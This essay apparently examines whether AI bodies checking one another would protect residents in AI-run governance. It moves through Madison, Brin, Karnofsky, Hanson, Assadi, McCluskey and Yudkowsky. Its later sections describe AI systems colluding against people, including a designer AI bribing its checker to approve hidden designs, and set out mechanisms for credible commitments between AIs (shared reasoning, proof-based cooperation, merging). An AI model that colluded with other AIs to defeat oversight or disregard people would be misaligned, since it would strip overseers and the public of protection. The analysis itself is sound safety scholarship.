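# Whether AI systems that check one another would protect people in AI-run governance

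## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI-run governance is an arrangement in which AI systems make, carry out or judge most of the binding public decisions in a country, such as the rules people must obey, the payments and permits they receive, and the rulings that settle their disputes. No country works this way today, but some writers have begun to ask how people could keep such an arrangement safe. One answer, borrowed from constitutional government, is to divide the work among several AI systems and give each the power to restrain the others. Critics worry that these systems may still reach agreements among themselves, and that the people who live under their decisions would have no part in those agreements. The dispute is over whether checks among AI systems protect people or only protect the systems from one another.

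### How much governments have handed over

Governments already use AI widely, mostly for office work. In the survey behind the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 countries reported using AI in at least one area of government. The OECD is a grouping of mostly wealthy democracies, though Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey. Thirty-one countries used AI for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 used it in policymaking and 12 in oversight. Brazil's Alice system, one of the oversight uses, already resembles a check on officials. It screens public purchases for signs of fraud and error, and in 2023 it screened nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits. Only 8 of the 36 countries had a channel through which citizens could comment on or complain about government AI. The survey period ended in 2024, so the counts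 miss most of the recent spread of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in the government's 2025 inventory, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They marked 445 as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the main basis for an outcome. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already running lacked some of the required information about how the agency limits the risks. Nearly 60% of all uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet started.

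Governments are also starting to use AI to help write rules, with people still checking the results. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes a British tool that sorted more than 50,000 submissions on water reform into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. He also reports a US plan to have Google's Gemini draft supporting text for new regulations.

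The United Arab Emirates probably has the boldest plan. In April 2026 its prime minister announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. He wrote that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as reported in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The strategy that the cabinet approved in November is worded more loosely. Its target is "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the firm Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that half is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but that problems of trust and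 accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. In May the minister of cabinet affairs said that his ministry was running around 140 AI assistants, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026).

None of this is AI-run governance, but the line between AI-assisted and AI-run governance is blurry. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the official who reviews an AI's output often does so after others have decided what the system should optimise and which data it should use. One of his examples is Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a model produces risk scores for child-welfare screening. If he is right, a government could move a long way towards AI-run governance while a human still signs every decision. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, in *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), thinks the move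 from tools that answer questions to systems that act on a government's behalf is already under way.

### Four AI bodies and the people under them

Suppose four AI bodies, each built by a different developer, run a country's entire government. A drafting body writes the rules. An executive body carries them out, which includes paying benefits, issuing permits and running the power grid. An audit body inspects the executive body's work and publishes its findings. A court decides disputes and can strike down rules. In the simplest version, nobody elects these bodies and nobody outside them can dismiss them. This lets us see what the checks achieve alone, before adding a vote, a veto or some other safeguard.

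A check is one body's power to block, expose or penalise what another body does. Examples are the court's power to strike down a rule and the audit body's power to publish its findings. Power-sharing divides authority so that no member can act alone on important matters. For example, the executive body cannot spend without a rule from the drafting body, which cannot pay anyone itself. Checks and power-sharing usually go together, but an auditor whose only power is to publish can check a government without sharing its power.

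A participant is a party whose agreement the arrangement needs, or who can make the others worse off if they ignore it. All four bodies are participants, and some people may be too. If the grid still depends on human engineers who can walk out, those engineers are participants even without a seat, and their leverage is the work they can withhold. A non-participant is a party who is bound by the decisions but has no seat and no way to make the others worse off.

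Exclusion means that people lose all effective say over what the governing systems decide and produce, or lose their secure share in it. A resident may live comfortably on an allowance, but that share is not secure if the four bodies could end it tomorrow.

Some residents own part of a developer, work in the office that sets the audit body's objectives, or direct an AI agent of their own that deals with the four bodies, but most do none of these things. The owners could in effect govern through the AIs if the AIs follow their directions, but shares in a developer that has lost control of its system give nobody a say. Mohseni (2026) makes a related point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, that when humans bargain with an AI that is only a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. People who direct the AIs can therefore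 exclude other residents, as can the AIs themselves, and a tenant who owns no AI may be unable to tell which has excluded her.

### Takeover and joint disregard

Takeover is the danger that one AI overpowers the rest. Suppose the executive body starts buying computing capacity for itself without authorization and ignores the court's order to stop. The audit body publishes the purchases, the drafting body cuts the budget, and the court voids the contracts. These three bodies have a reason to act that doesn't depend on concern for residents, because each would lose its office if the executive body won.

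Joint disregard is the danger that the AIs keep one another in check but together ignore the people they govern. Imagine a power shortage in winter. The drafting body writes a rule that the data centres running the four bodies get electricity before homes do. The executive body applies the rule exactly. The audit body checks the meter readings against the rule and publishes its finding that they match. A tenant sues, and the court rules that the drafting body followed the proper procedure. The tenant's flat stays cold even though no body has exceeded its powers or hidden anything.

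A check needs an event that triggers it and a body with a reason to use it. When one body intrudes on another's authority, the intrusion provides both, because the second body has a reason to regain its authority. In the power shortage, the rule harms the tenant, who is not one of the bodies. The designers could provide the missing trigger by adding a new ground for objection, for example that no rule may leave homes without heat. The court could then strike down the rule, but it would still need a reason to do so when it would lose its own electricity as a result.

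Joint disregard does not require collusion, in which a checker and the party it checks cooperate against those the check should serve. It can arise without any communication among the four bodies if each prefers, for its own reasons, that the data centres stay on. It is disputed whether real AI systems would have such preferences or would deliberately cooperate against people. The audit body could instead take the residents' side because its developer earns more when they are better off. The same check would then work against both dangers, but this would depend on the audit body's incentives, which dividing the powers does not create.

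Power-sharing may even make joint disregard harder to undo. If all four bodies must consent to repeal a rule, any one of them can keep the electricity rule in force after the other three have agreed to repeal it.

Peace among the governing parties is also weak evidence that people are doing well. Mohseni distinguishes what a party would have if it had never met the other from what it would have if bargaining between them failed. Bargaining guarantees a party only what it would have if bargaining failed. Suppose residents had a living standard of 100 before AI, and a breakdown with the AIs would reduce it by 60%. They will then accept anything above 40. An agreement at 55 is peaceful and both sides prefer it to a breakdown, but it leaves the residents with little more than half of what they once had. These residents are participants, meaning that the AIs need their agreement. The bargain doesn't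 guarantee even 40 to a non-participant, because nobody needs her agreement.

A natural response is to appoint a fifth AI to watch the other four on behalf of residents. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, describe this as the usual proposal for AI agents in general, because only algorithmic institutions seem fast enough to supervise other algorithmic institutions. They warn that adding layers of such controllers can end up excluding humans. In the four-body country, the fifth AI would also need a motive to side with residents, which is the same problem residents already had with the other four.

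### Madison's two controls

James Madison gave the classic statement of the theory of rival offices in *The Federalist 51* (6 February 1788), which he wrote under the pen name Publius to defend the proposed United States Constitution. He wanted to keep the legislature, executive and courts separate in practice. Boundaries on paper had proved inadequate, so he proposed arranging the offices in a way that would lead their holders to defend the boundaries themselves. The members of each department should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on the others for their pay. Above all, each department needs the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the rest. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", because an official who wants to keep his own powers will protect the constitution when he defends them.

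Rivalry between offices is the part of the theory that carries over most easily to AI, but Madison ranked it second. He called a dependence on the people "the primary controul on the government" and rivalry one of the "auxiliary precautions" that experience had shown to be necessary as well. Even rivalry depends on the people, since under a strict version of the scheme they would make every appointment, through separate channels. Madison allowed exceptions, chiefly for judges, whose permanent tenure "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them. But those judges would serve in a government whose other branches drew their authority from the people.

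By dependence he meant that representatives must win re-election to keep their office. *Federalist 52*, which followed two days later, names frequent elections as the only policy that can effectually secure it. *Federalist 57* (19 February 1788) lists the ties that should bind members of the House of Representatives to their constituents. Voters will have chosen them for their good qualities, they will feel some gratitude for the honour, and their pride and vanity will attach them to the system that raised them. The essay judges all of this "very insufficient" without frequent elections, which force representatives to think ahead to the day when they will return to ordinary life unless they have earned another term. It adds one more tie, that representatives can make no law that does not apply in full to themselves and their friends.

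These ties mostly don't bind the four AI bodies. Nobody elects them, though a contract that expires every two years might partly substitute for an election if residents, or someone residents can vote out, decide whether to renew it. If the executive body runs procurement, renewal depends on one of the four bodies and the tie to residents is gone. Living under one's own laws is an even weaker tie, because the drafting body doesn't pay rent or get cold and has no ordinary life to return to. Gratitude is harder to judge, since a developer might train something like it into a system. That would be a matter of alignment, the degree to which an AI's aims include the interests of people, and dividing the offices adds nothing to it.

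Madison also considered an arrangement similar to the four-body country, and argued against it. He wrote that a republic has to guard society against its rulers and one part of society against another. One way to protect a minority is to set up a power independent of society as a whole, as hereditary governments do. He called this "a precarious security", because such a power may take up the unjust views of the majority as readily as the rightful interests of the minority, and may turn against both. He preferred a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. Four unelected AI bodies are a power independent of society, however well they balance one another. A defender might reply that Madison was thinking of kings, and that developers could make an AI more impartial than any king. Perhaps they could, but then people would be protected by the AI's impartiality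 rather than by the bodies checking one another.

### Copying the rivalry without the elections

Without dependence on the people, Madison's scheme is reduced to a set of offices, each with the means and the motive to protect itself. This still makes takeover harder, and residents under a single unchecked AI would probably be worse off. But it gives residents no claim of their own, and there is some reason to doubt that rivalry alone works well even among human officials. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, treat checks as a complement to elections and argue that where institutions are weak, checks can make politicians cheaper for an organised elite to buy.

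Some recent designs for AI agents closely follow the form of a constitution. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) applies the split between legislature, executive and judiciary to autonomous agents, with a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms) in place of the constitution. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a fuller version for economies in which agents with different owners trade and work together. The agents write the operating rules as smart contracts, deterministic software executes them, and humans adjudicate. Humans also write a layer of foundational contracts that no agent can change, and they set the standards the system uses to score agents. Every agent can be traced to a human owner, who bears the penalties for what it does.

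AgentCity therefore keeps a form of human control, but only the agents' owners hold it. Ruan and Zhang expect that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents will collectively behave in line with human intentions. For owners this seems a fair hope. The tenant who owns no agent has no place in the chain of accountability and has to trust that owners will be reasonable toward her too. Publius described the electors of the House as "not the rich more than the poor", which overstated how widely the vote was held in 1788. A franchise of agent owners would also fall short of that description, unless every resident owned an agent and the agents were roughly equal in strength.

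## The case that rival AI systems will hold one another to account

A defender of rival AI systems can accept that nobody elects the four bodies and still think the tenant is fairly safe. The argument is roughly that competition under rules has restrained powerful people before, and that AIs could restrain one another in the same way, faster than people could. The AIs would also have their own reasons to maintain such a system, and they would find it hard to limit its protections to themselves, so people would be protected too. Different writers supply different parts of this argument, and the tenant's safety depends most on the claim that the protections would extend to people.

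### Rivalry among the powerful

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, argues from history that only accountability has ever curbed the powerful. He says societies achieved it by making their elites compete under rules in markets, science, elections and courts. Lawyers, for example, expose the weak points in each other's cases, and experts do the same with theories. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He concedes that it has never worked perfectly and that cheats always threaten to corrupt it.

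He thinks most people picture future AI as the property of a few giant companies and states, as software that copies itself everywhere, or as one supreme machine. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, respectively. He proposes many distinct AIs of roughly equal strength, each with an identity that others can verify before dealing with it. An AI would earn rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, for exposing another's misconduct.

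The main attraction is speed. Regulators work slowly, and any country can opt out of their rules, but a rival AI can improve along with the AI it watches. Nobody has to list every kind of misconduct in advance. If one AI learned to manipulate whole populations, Brin would rely on others with the same skill to detect and denounce it. In a May update to his book *AIlien Minds* (2026), he also argues against sealing AIs off from the world, because isolation gives them a reason to escape, some will eventually manage it, and later AIs will descend from those.

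The history supports Brin less than he suggests, because in most of his arenas competitors win by satisfying an outside party. Lawyers have to persuade a judge or jury, and companies need customers. Rival AIs would serve residents in the same way if residents, or someone answerable to them, controlled the rewards. Brin seems to assume this, since he wants AIs to denounce whatever "we" find objectionable. But if the executive body controls the processors, it decides which denunciations to reward, and it may give the audit body nothing for reporting that homes are cold.

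Brin has also publicised evidence that complicates his case. In a March blog post, Brin (2026) cited a study, "Agents of Chaos", which by his account found that competing AI agents drift towards manipulation, collusion and sabotage. He treats this as evolution at work. The finding suggests that competition alone won't produce accountability and that the outcome depends almost entirely on what the AIs are competing for. Brin ends the WIRED essay by admitting that he doesn't know whether his proposal will work, though he thinks nothing else can.

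### AIs that criticise one another before a human referee

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a more modest hope in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without references. Some applicants want to help, some only want to please her, and some want to steal. She can't judge them directly, but she may be able to have them criticise one another, so that she only needs to check basic facts.

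Whether this works for AIs depends on what each one is trained to do. An AI that finds a security flaw might keep it secret in case it becomes useful later. Karnofsky suggests training other AIs that earn rewards only for finding and patching flaws. Several would work at once, and each would do well only by catching what the others had missed. An AI that kept a flaw secret would lose its reward and couldn't be confident the others would stay quiet. AI auditors could also earn rewards for showing that an answer people liked is misleading. Such an auditor may be harder to fool than a person, because fooling it might be like fooling a copy of oneself. Karnofsky cites an early experiment in which an AI's critiques of its own answers helped people rate those answers more accurately.

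He expects trouble if auditors find that silence serves their own aims, or if the arguments between AIs become too hard for people to follow. Auditors that differ a lot from one another might find it harder to coordinate. But he thinks very capable AIs could coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

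His scheme keeps a person in charge throughout. The eight-year-old owns the company and makes the appointment, while residents of the four-body country do neither. So his argument mostly supports having AIs check one another while people still decide which AIs to train and use, and supports it less once people have given up that decision.

### Institutions that later AIs would rather join than replace

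The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on emerging technologies, proposes a longer-term plan in its book *Gaming the Future* to bring AIs into the system of voluntary exchange that people already use. The book's *Overview* chapter defines an interaction as voluntary when each party is free to take part or not. Because people usually consent only to what they expect to benefit them, voluntary interactions tend to be "Pareto-preferred", meaning that they make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The institute cites falling violence and improvements in health and education as evidence that this system has worked. Under this plan, nobody would need to settle what an AI should value, as long as the AI could get what it wants only by consent.

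The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* takes Madison's rivalry between offices as its model and accepts slow government in order to avoid tyranny. It argues that an AI that is a small player among many would want to uphold a similar framework, because it needs the others' services to reach its own goals. Dealing by consent would then become a Schelling point, an arrangement that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so. The chapter warns that this expectation could collapse if one player grew almost as large as all the others combined, and that AIs able to read one another's code might make binding commitments that people can't match.

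The Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* argues that much more capable AIs would keep institutions that people designed only if using them is worth more to the AIs than trying to overthrow them. Suppose an AI expects 100 units of whatever it values if it stays within the rules, 200 if it revolts and succeeds, and nothing if it revolts and fails. A revolt with a 30% chance of success is worth 60 units, so the AI stays within the rules, but at a 60% chance it is worth 120, so the AI revolts.

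An AI that acts alone against people is unlikely to succeed if it has strong rivals, but all the AIs acting together could be almost certain to succeed. To protect people, then, the institutions must offer the AIs something they would lose by excluding people.

One candidate is trade. The institute cites comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from specialising even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make two repairs. In the time each takes to make one repair, the AI could write two reports and the person only half a report. Both gain if the person makes repairs and trades each one to the AI for one report.

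The principle guarantees gains from trade, but those gains may be too small to live on. The person in the example earns two reports an hour, which may not buy food if AIs bid up the price of land and energy. Robin Hanson, an economist who is otherwise optimistic about living with AIs, compares this to what happened to horses in *Seek Peace, Not Values* on Overcoming Bias. When cars replaced them, most horses could not earn enough to cover their subsistence.

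Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, offers a reason that doesn't depend on human labour. He contrasts pyramid-shaped societies, where a few people at the top control everything, with flatter, diamond-shaped ones. Diamonds are less stable but far better at finding errors and creating wealth, and he expects intelligent AIs to notice this. They may also wonder why the universe looks empty of other civilisations. Brin guesses that most slid into pyramids and stagnated, which would give AIs a reason to try the less natural diamond shape. That would mean keeping many kinds of AI to check one another, and including people "to whatever extent we are capable".

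The need for fresh critics is a better argument for variety among AIs than for including people, because a society of AIs could build another kind of AI to do the criticising, unless people catch errors that no AI would. Brin himself expects AIs to find it hard to keep their separate parts truly competing, and he grants that diversity inconveniences any AI that already dominates. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* recounts an earlier exchange in which Michael Anissimov raised a more basic doubt, that an AI might have no motive to care about an invitation to join society. The institute's post bases its hope on the advantages of belonging to civilisation, which it considers so large that a rational AI would join. That may well be right, but an AI could enjoy most of those advantages in a civilisation of other AIs.

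### Shared law and the fear of being next

Hanson's own argument is about law. *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009) asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would care whether they could prosper there and be safe from theft, and much less about how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. Someone choosing a place to retire would worry less about whether anyone wanted her skills, but she would still need the law to protect her savings. Hanson thinks people will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than humans. He argues that people could then live comfortably on what they own if robots apply the same law to people as to one another.

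His case depends on that condition. In a later post, he points out that peace between distant strangers already depends more on commitments and monitoring than on empathy. He recommends that people and robots live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and that institutions treat the two groups as similarly as possible.

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why AIs might keep the law without caring about people. It defines law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. A few members who want to rob a minority must recruit a majority before the rest find out. Everyone they approach has a reason to report them, because joining or even keeping quiet could bring punishment.

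According to the argument from precedent, AIs that succeeded in expropriating people would also endanger themselves, because they would weaken the rules that protect their own property. They would belong to a smaller group that had shown it would rob a minority, so each would have more reason to expect another expropriation. Some might be sure of staying on the winning side, but the plan needs a majority, and many others would be less sure.

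Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes the fullest modern version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026). He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth roughly a trillion dollars, when they could amend the Constitution to allow it and would win a war over it. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He would give AIs property so that they too had something to lose.

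Assadi's historical evidence is Russia after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation probably doesn't explain all of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from people whose work the country needed, and as Filan objects, incentives to work matter much less when the owners produce nothing.

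The argument could still hold if taking people's property put the AIs' own property at risk. Suppose an AI owns 1,000 units of wealth and would receive 10 more as its share of everything people own. If taking part raises its chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, it expects to lose more than it gains. The richer AIs become relative to people, the smaller the risk needed to deter them. But if taking people's property adds no risk, even a tiny gain is a reason to do it.

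The argument also applies only to what people own. Hanson suggests that modest savings today could support many descendants, but a tenant with no savings has no property for the law to protect. The four bodies could end her allowance without taking anyone's property. The electricity rule doesn't take property either, and because AIs don't live in flats, they have no reason to fear the same treatment.

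### A line that protects only AIs

The AIs could try to avoid the precedent by agreeing that their law covers only AIs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies this as the main danger to its own argument. An obvious dividing line lets the stronger side act together without conspiring, because each member can guess what the others will do. It also makes the robbery look like a special case, so the robbers have less reason to fear being robbed themselves. The essay therefore recommends a wide range of AIs and human-AI combinations, which would make the line less obvious, and warns against having separate laws for humans and AIs.

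Such a line lasted for decades in the United States, which had dependable property law among free citizens while it let some of them own other people. It took a war to end this. Assadi cites a related case, the expulsion of the Cherokees and other tribes that had made treaties with the federal government. He argues that the expulsion harmed Americans because other tribes then took their offers less seriously. If he is right, the harm from setting a bad precedent was real but didn't deter the government.

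Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into AIs and people. He points out that most natural divisions never lead to war, and that coalitions mixing the two seem just as likely. He thinks the danger is greatest when a separate and much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one, as when the British colonised Tasmania. If AIs join the economy gradually, he expects people to be in a position more like that of a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon doesn't take the man's cart, even though he could never understand the company's internal systems.

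Filan proposes a different line, between those who still do useful work and those who don't. Assadi has a good reply, which is that today's useful AI may become obsolete when better models arrive, leaving it in the same position as people, with savings but no work. Even an AI that was sure of staying useful might worry that weaker AIs would strike if they saw others losing their property. Filan answers that the stronger AI could replace the strikers with copies of itself, and that designers might make AIs easy to upgrade so that few become obsolete. Assadi's reply is also much weaker against a line between AIs and people, because an AI that became obsolete would stay on the same side of it.

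*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes that AIs would see mistreating people as a bad precedent. It argues that nobody concludes a farmer is a thief because he takes eggs from his hen. It adds that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, and then they wouldn't need to judge an AI's honesty by how it treats people. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AIs may still have to judge one another by past behaviour.

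Human behavior gives some reason to doubt the argument. Filan notes that people still eat pigs, though they could spare them in the hope that AIs will later follow the example and spare people. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk, who presumably have thought about it, aren't vegetarians either.

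The argument from precedent seems strongest where AIs and people hold the same kinds of property, work in the same organisations and use the same courts. The four-body country is close to the opposite. Its constitution clearly divides AIs from people by giving AIs every office, while the argument depends on that division being unclear.

### McCluskey's reply to the Foresight Institute

Peter McCluskey replied to *Gaming the Future* on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in July 2022. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the Foresight Institute's view and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AIs would cooperate so closely that they would act as one. McCluskey can't tell which view is closer to the truth, and he finds that frightening.

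His main objection is that the United States Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AIs will probably have better tools for colluding. They might exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting ideas into words, and agree terms in seconds. They might also hold one another to contracts so strictly that they become reluctant to deal with a person who once missed a deadline by five seconds. AIs could then keep one another in check and still treat people as an unchecked government would.

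Cats are his first example of what this could be like for the weaker side. They have been surprisingly successful at getting people to feed them, pet them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to sterilise cats, with owners putting social pressure on one another and vets coordinating to make it easier. Cats can't influence any of this, so in the terms used here they are well-treated non-participants.

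The Amish are a more hopeful case, and in some ways they coordinate better than their neighbours. They can negotiate lower medical fees because their communities expel anyone who files a lawsuit, which makes a promise not to sue believable. However, they don't form groups of more than a few hundred people and have almost no professional leaders, so they struggle to keep a style of medical care suited to small communities while large bureaucracies take over the medicine around them. McCluskey considers their position fairly tenuous because they are thriving in North America but could not sustain their culture in Europe. He expects that if modern Americans can barely maintain suitable institutions with the Amish, maintaining them between people and AIs will be harder.

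He adds two shorter examples. Farmers want to own sheep that roam, while foragers probably think no one owns a sheep until someone kills it, and the farmers are likely to be better organised for a fight. Children in a kindergarten class could in principle bargain together for more cookies, but their teachers can draw on a century of experience with children, and the children will leave the class within a year.

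McCluskey also doubts that "voluntary" has a clear enough meaning to protect anyone. Some Amish communities object to bright colours on their buggies, but governments want them to display orange safety triangles. Whether that requirement interferes with a voluntary choice may depend on whether a road is property or a commons. Waste heat from computers raises the same problem on a larger scale, because running enough AIs could make much of the Earth hard to live on. The AIs might ignore people's complaints, or decide that people must become software for their own safety and aren't mature enough to choose for themselves.

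The Foresight Institute accepts part of this, writing that the meaning of voluntarism emerges from negotiation. But then much depends on who negotiates. In the winter power shortage, the drafting body could declare that the grid belongs to the data centres, and the homes would go cold without any breach of consent as the law defined it. McCluskey suspects that a simple rule of consent suits humans partly because they are bad at agreeing on good complicated rules. AIs that are better at this might prefer a complicated rule, which could contain exceptions for people.

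He also does not think people can count on refusing to hire anyone who breaks a contract, a sanction the institute calls a powerful cultural technology. He writes that modern humans sometimes worry about being rejected by the Amish or by cats, but rarely by foragers. He expects that general-purpose AIs will similarly stop relying on human employers.

McCluskey doesn't accept all of Yudkowsky's view either. He thinks AIs at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate as completely as Yudkowsky expects, and that people may have some bargaining power at that stage, though he isn't sure what it would gain them. He attributes much of the dispute to the two sides imagining different kinds of inequality. The Foresight Institute imagines gaps like those among humans, while Yudkowsky imagines gaps like the one between humans and chimpanzees, where a better balance of power among humans does little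 for the chimpanzees.

McCluskey concludes that checks among AIs would at best leave people "in a precarious position". He considers building a great many AIs that each hold roughly human values, in the hope that their errors cancel out, but thinks this is too optimistic because the errors would probably be similar and the AIs unequal in power. He prefers the researcher Eric Drexler's approach, which uses many AIs with narrow tasks under conditions that make collusion harder. He thinks the added burden is bearable, but doubts that ordinary developers will accept it unless many people are worried about collusion. He sees a 50% chance of the optimistic outcome, in which Drexler's ideas give people time to build something more stable with the help of superintelligent advice.

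## The case that AI systems will agree among themselves and leave people out

The more pessimistic of the two views that McCluskey placed himself between comes from Yudkowsky (2022). In points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, he imagines 20 superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that have different goals and share the world with humanity. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the 20 cooperate with one another but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't tell which promises it will keep.

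In point 35, Yudkowsky argues that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if people try to play them off against each other. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves the designs, and the people who relied on the check get no warning. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the two of them.

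The argument has four premises:

1. Each AI gains if the AIs agree on a division instead of holding one another back.
2. The AIs can make their agreements credible to one another.
3. People can't verify these agreements or join them.
4. Including people would leave each AI with a smaller share.

It also assumes that the AIs care little about people, which Yudkowsky defends at length elsewhere in the list.

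### Dividing the human share

Suppose two rival AIs, A and B, each control 40 units of resources, and people control 20. Each AI can defend people's share or try to take it. If both try, they succeed and get 10 units each. If only one tries, the other stops it, and each AI loses 5 units in the fight. Each AI acts only to increase its own total.

| | B defends people | B takes the human share |
|---|---|---|
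| **A defends people** | A 40, B 40, people 20 | A 35, B 35, people 20 |
| **A takes the human share** | A 35, B 35, people 20 | A 50, B 50, people 0 |

A should do whatever it expects B to do, because it gets 40 rather than 35 by defending people when B does, and 50 rather than 35 by taking when B does. Both arrangements are stable, but both AIs prefer the one that leaves people with nothing. Taking is the better bet for A if it thinks the chance that B will join is more than one in four.

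The designers could respond by rewarding loyalty, much as Brin would reward AIs that expose misconduct. Suppose an AI that tries to take the human share alone must pay a fine of 20 units to the AI that stopped it. A lone defender now ends up with 55 units and a lone taker with 15. Each AI then does better by defending people, whatever the other does. But if both defend, each gets 40, when each could have had 50 if both had taken the human share. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each is tempted not to. Here, the AIs would be cooperating at the expense of people. The fine protects people as long as someone can collect it and neither AI can make promises that the other believes.

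### Three ways to make a promise credible

Two AIs could coordinate without communicating. There is usually a best action for a given goal and situation, so as the AIs get better at reasoning, they should make fewer mistakes of their own and think more alike. A can then expect B, which faces the same choice, to decide as A does. They are unlikely to act differently, so A is choosing between 50 units if both take and 40 if neither does. B reasons the same way, so both take. Secretly planning to betray B wouldn't help A, because B would probably come up with the same plan. Even with the fine in place, A does better by taking if it is more than 80% sure that B's choice will match its own.

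Thane Ruthenis, who has written about why rival AIs would conspire against people, compares AIs agreeing among themselves to three suspects being questioned separately by the police. Two of them know each other so well that they give the same alibi without rehearsing it. The third doesn't know them as well, so his story differs and looks like a lie. The other two bear him no malice, and AIs could just as easily leave people out without bearing them any.

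Whether two AI systems, A and B, would both leave people out depends on a disputed question about rational choice. A's decision doesn't cause B's, so an AI that considers only what its own decision causes will still defend people when there is a fine, because defending pays more whatever the other AI does. For both to leave people out despite the fine, each must treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

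One AI system can more easily believe another's promise if it can read the program that will carry the promise out. The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither side gains by switching to another program, because switching would end the cooperation. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even adding a comment to one copy's code would end it. Four AI-run bodies from four developers could not rely on this method, because their programs would differ.

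A better program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate with each other, although, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, they seem likely to get stuck, each waiting to prove something about the other. They avoid this because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove that implication from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds this proof if it searches far enough, and cooperates.

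*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) showed that agents of this kind don't need identical code to cooperate, and that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. In the example with the fine, A would try to take the human share only after proving that B would too, so A would never be the one that pays.

Real AIs will rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. They matched eight small programs against one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation stands for collusion, and varied how much the programs learned about which opponent they faced and how confident they had to be before cooperating. When programs required 80% confidence, they always ended up defecting if the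 information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50% confidence, removing 7% or 14% of the uncertainty was enough, depending on the type of information. Programs that required certainty needed to know exactly which program they faced.

The third way is for the AIs to merge. In the mailing list post *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies, which can either trade with each other or combine. A and B would first agree on how much weight to give each one's goals. They would then build a new AI to pursue the weighted average, check it during construction, and hand over everything they own to it. Dai thinks it is much easier to check a new AI while building it than to prove what code an existing AI is running. After the merger, neither side would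 have to negotiate or enforce contracts with the other. He suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one for this reason.

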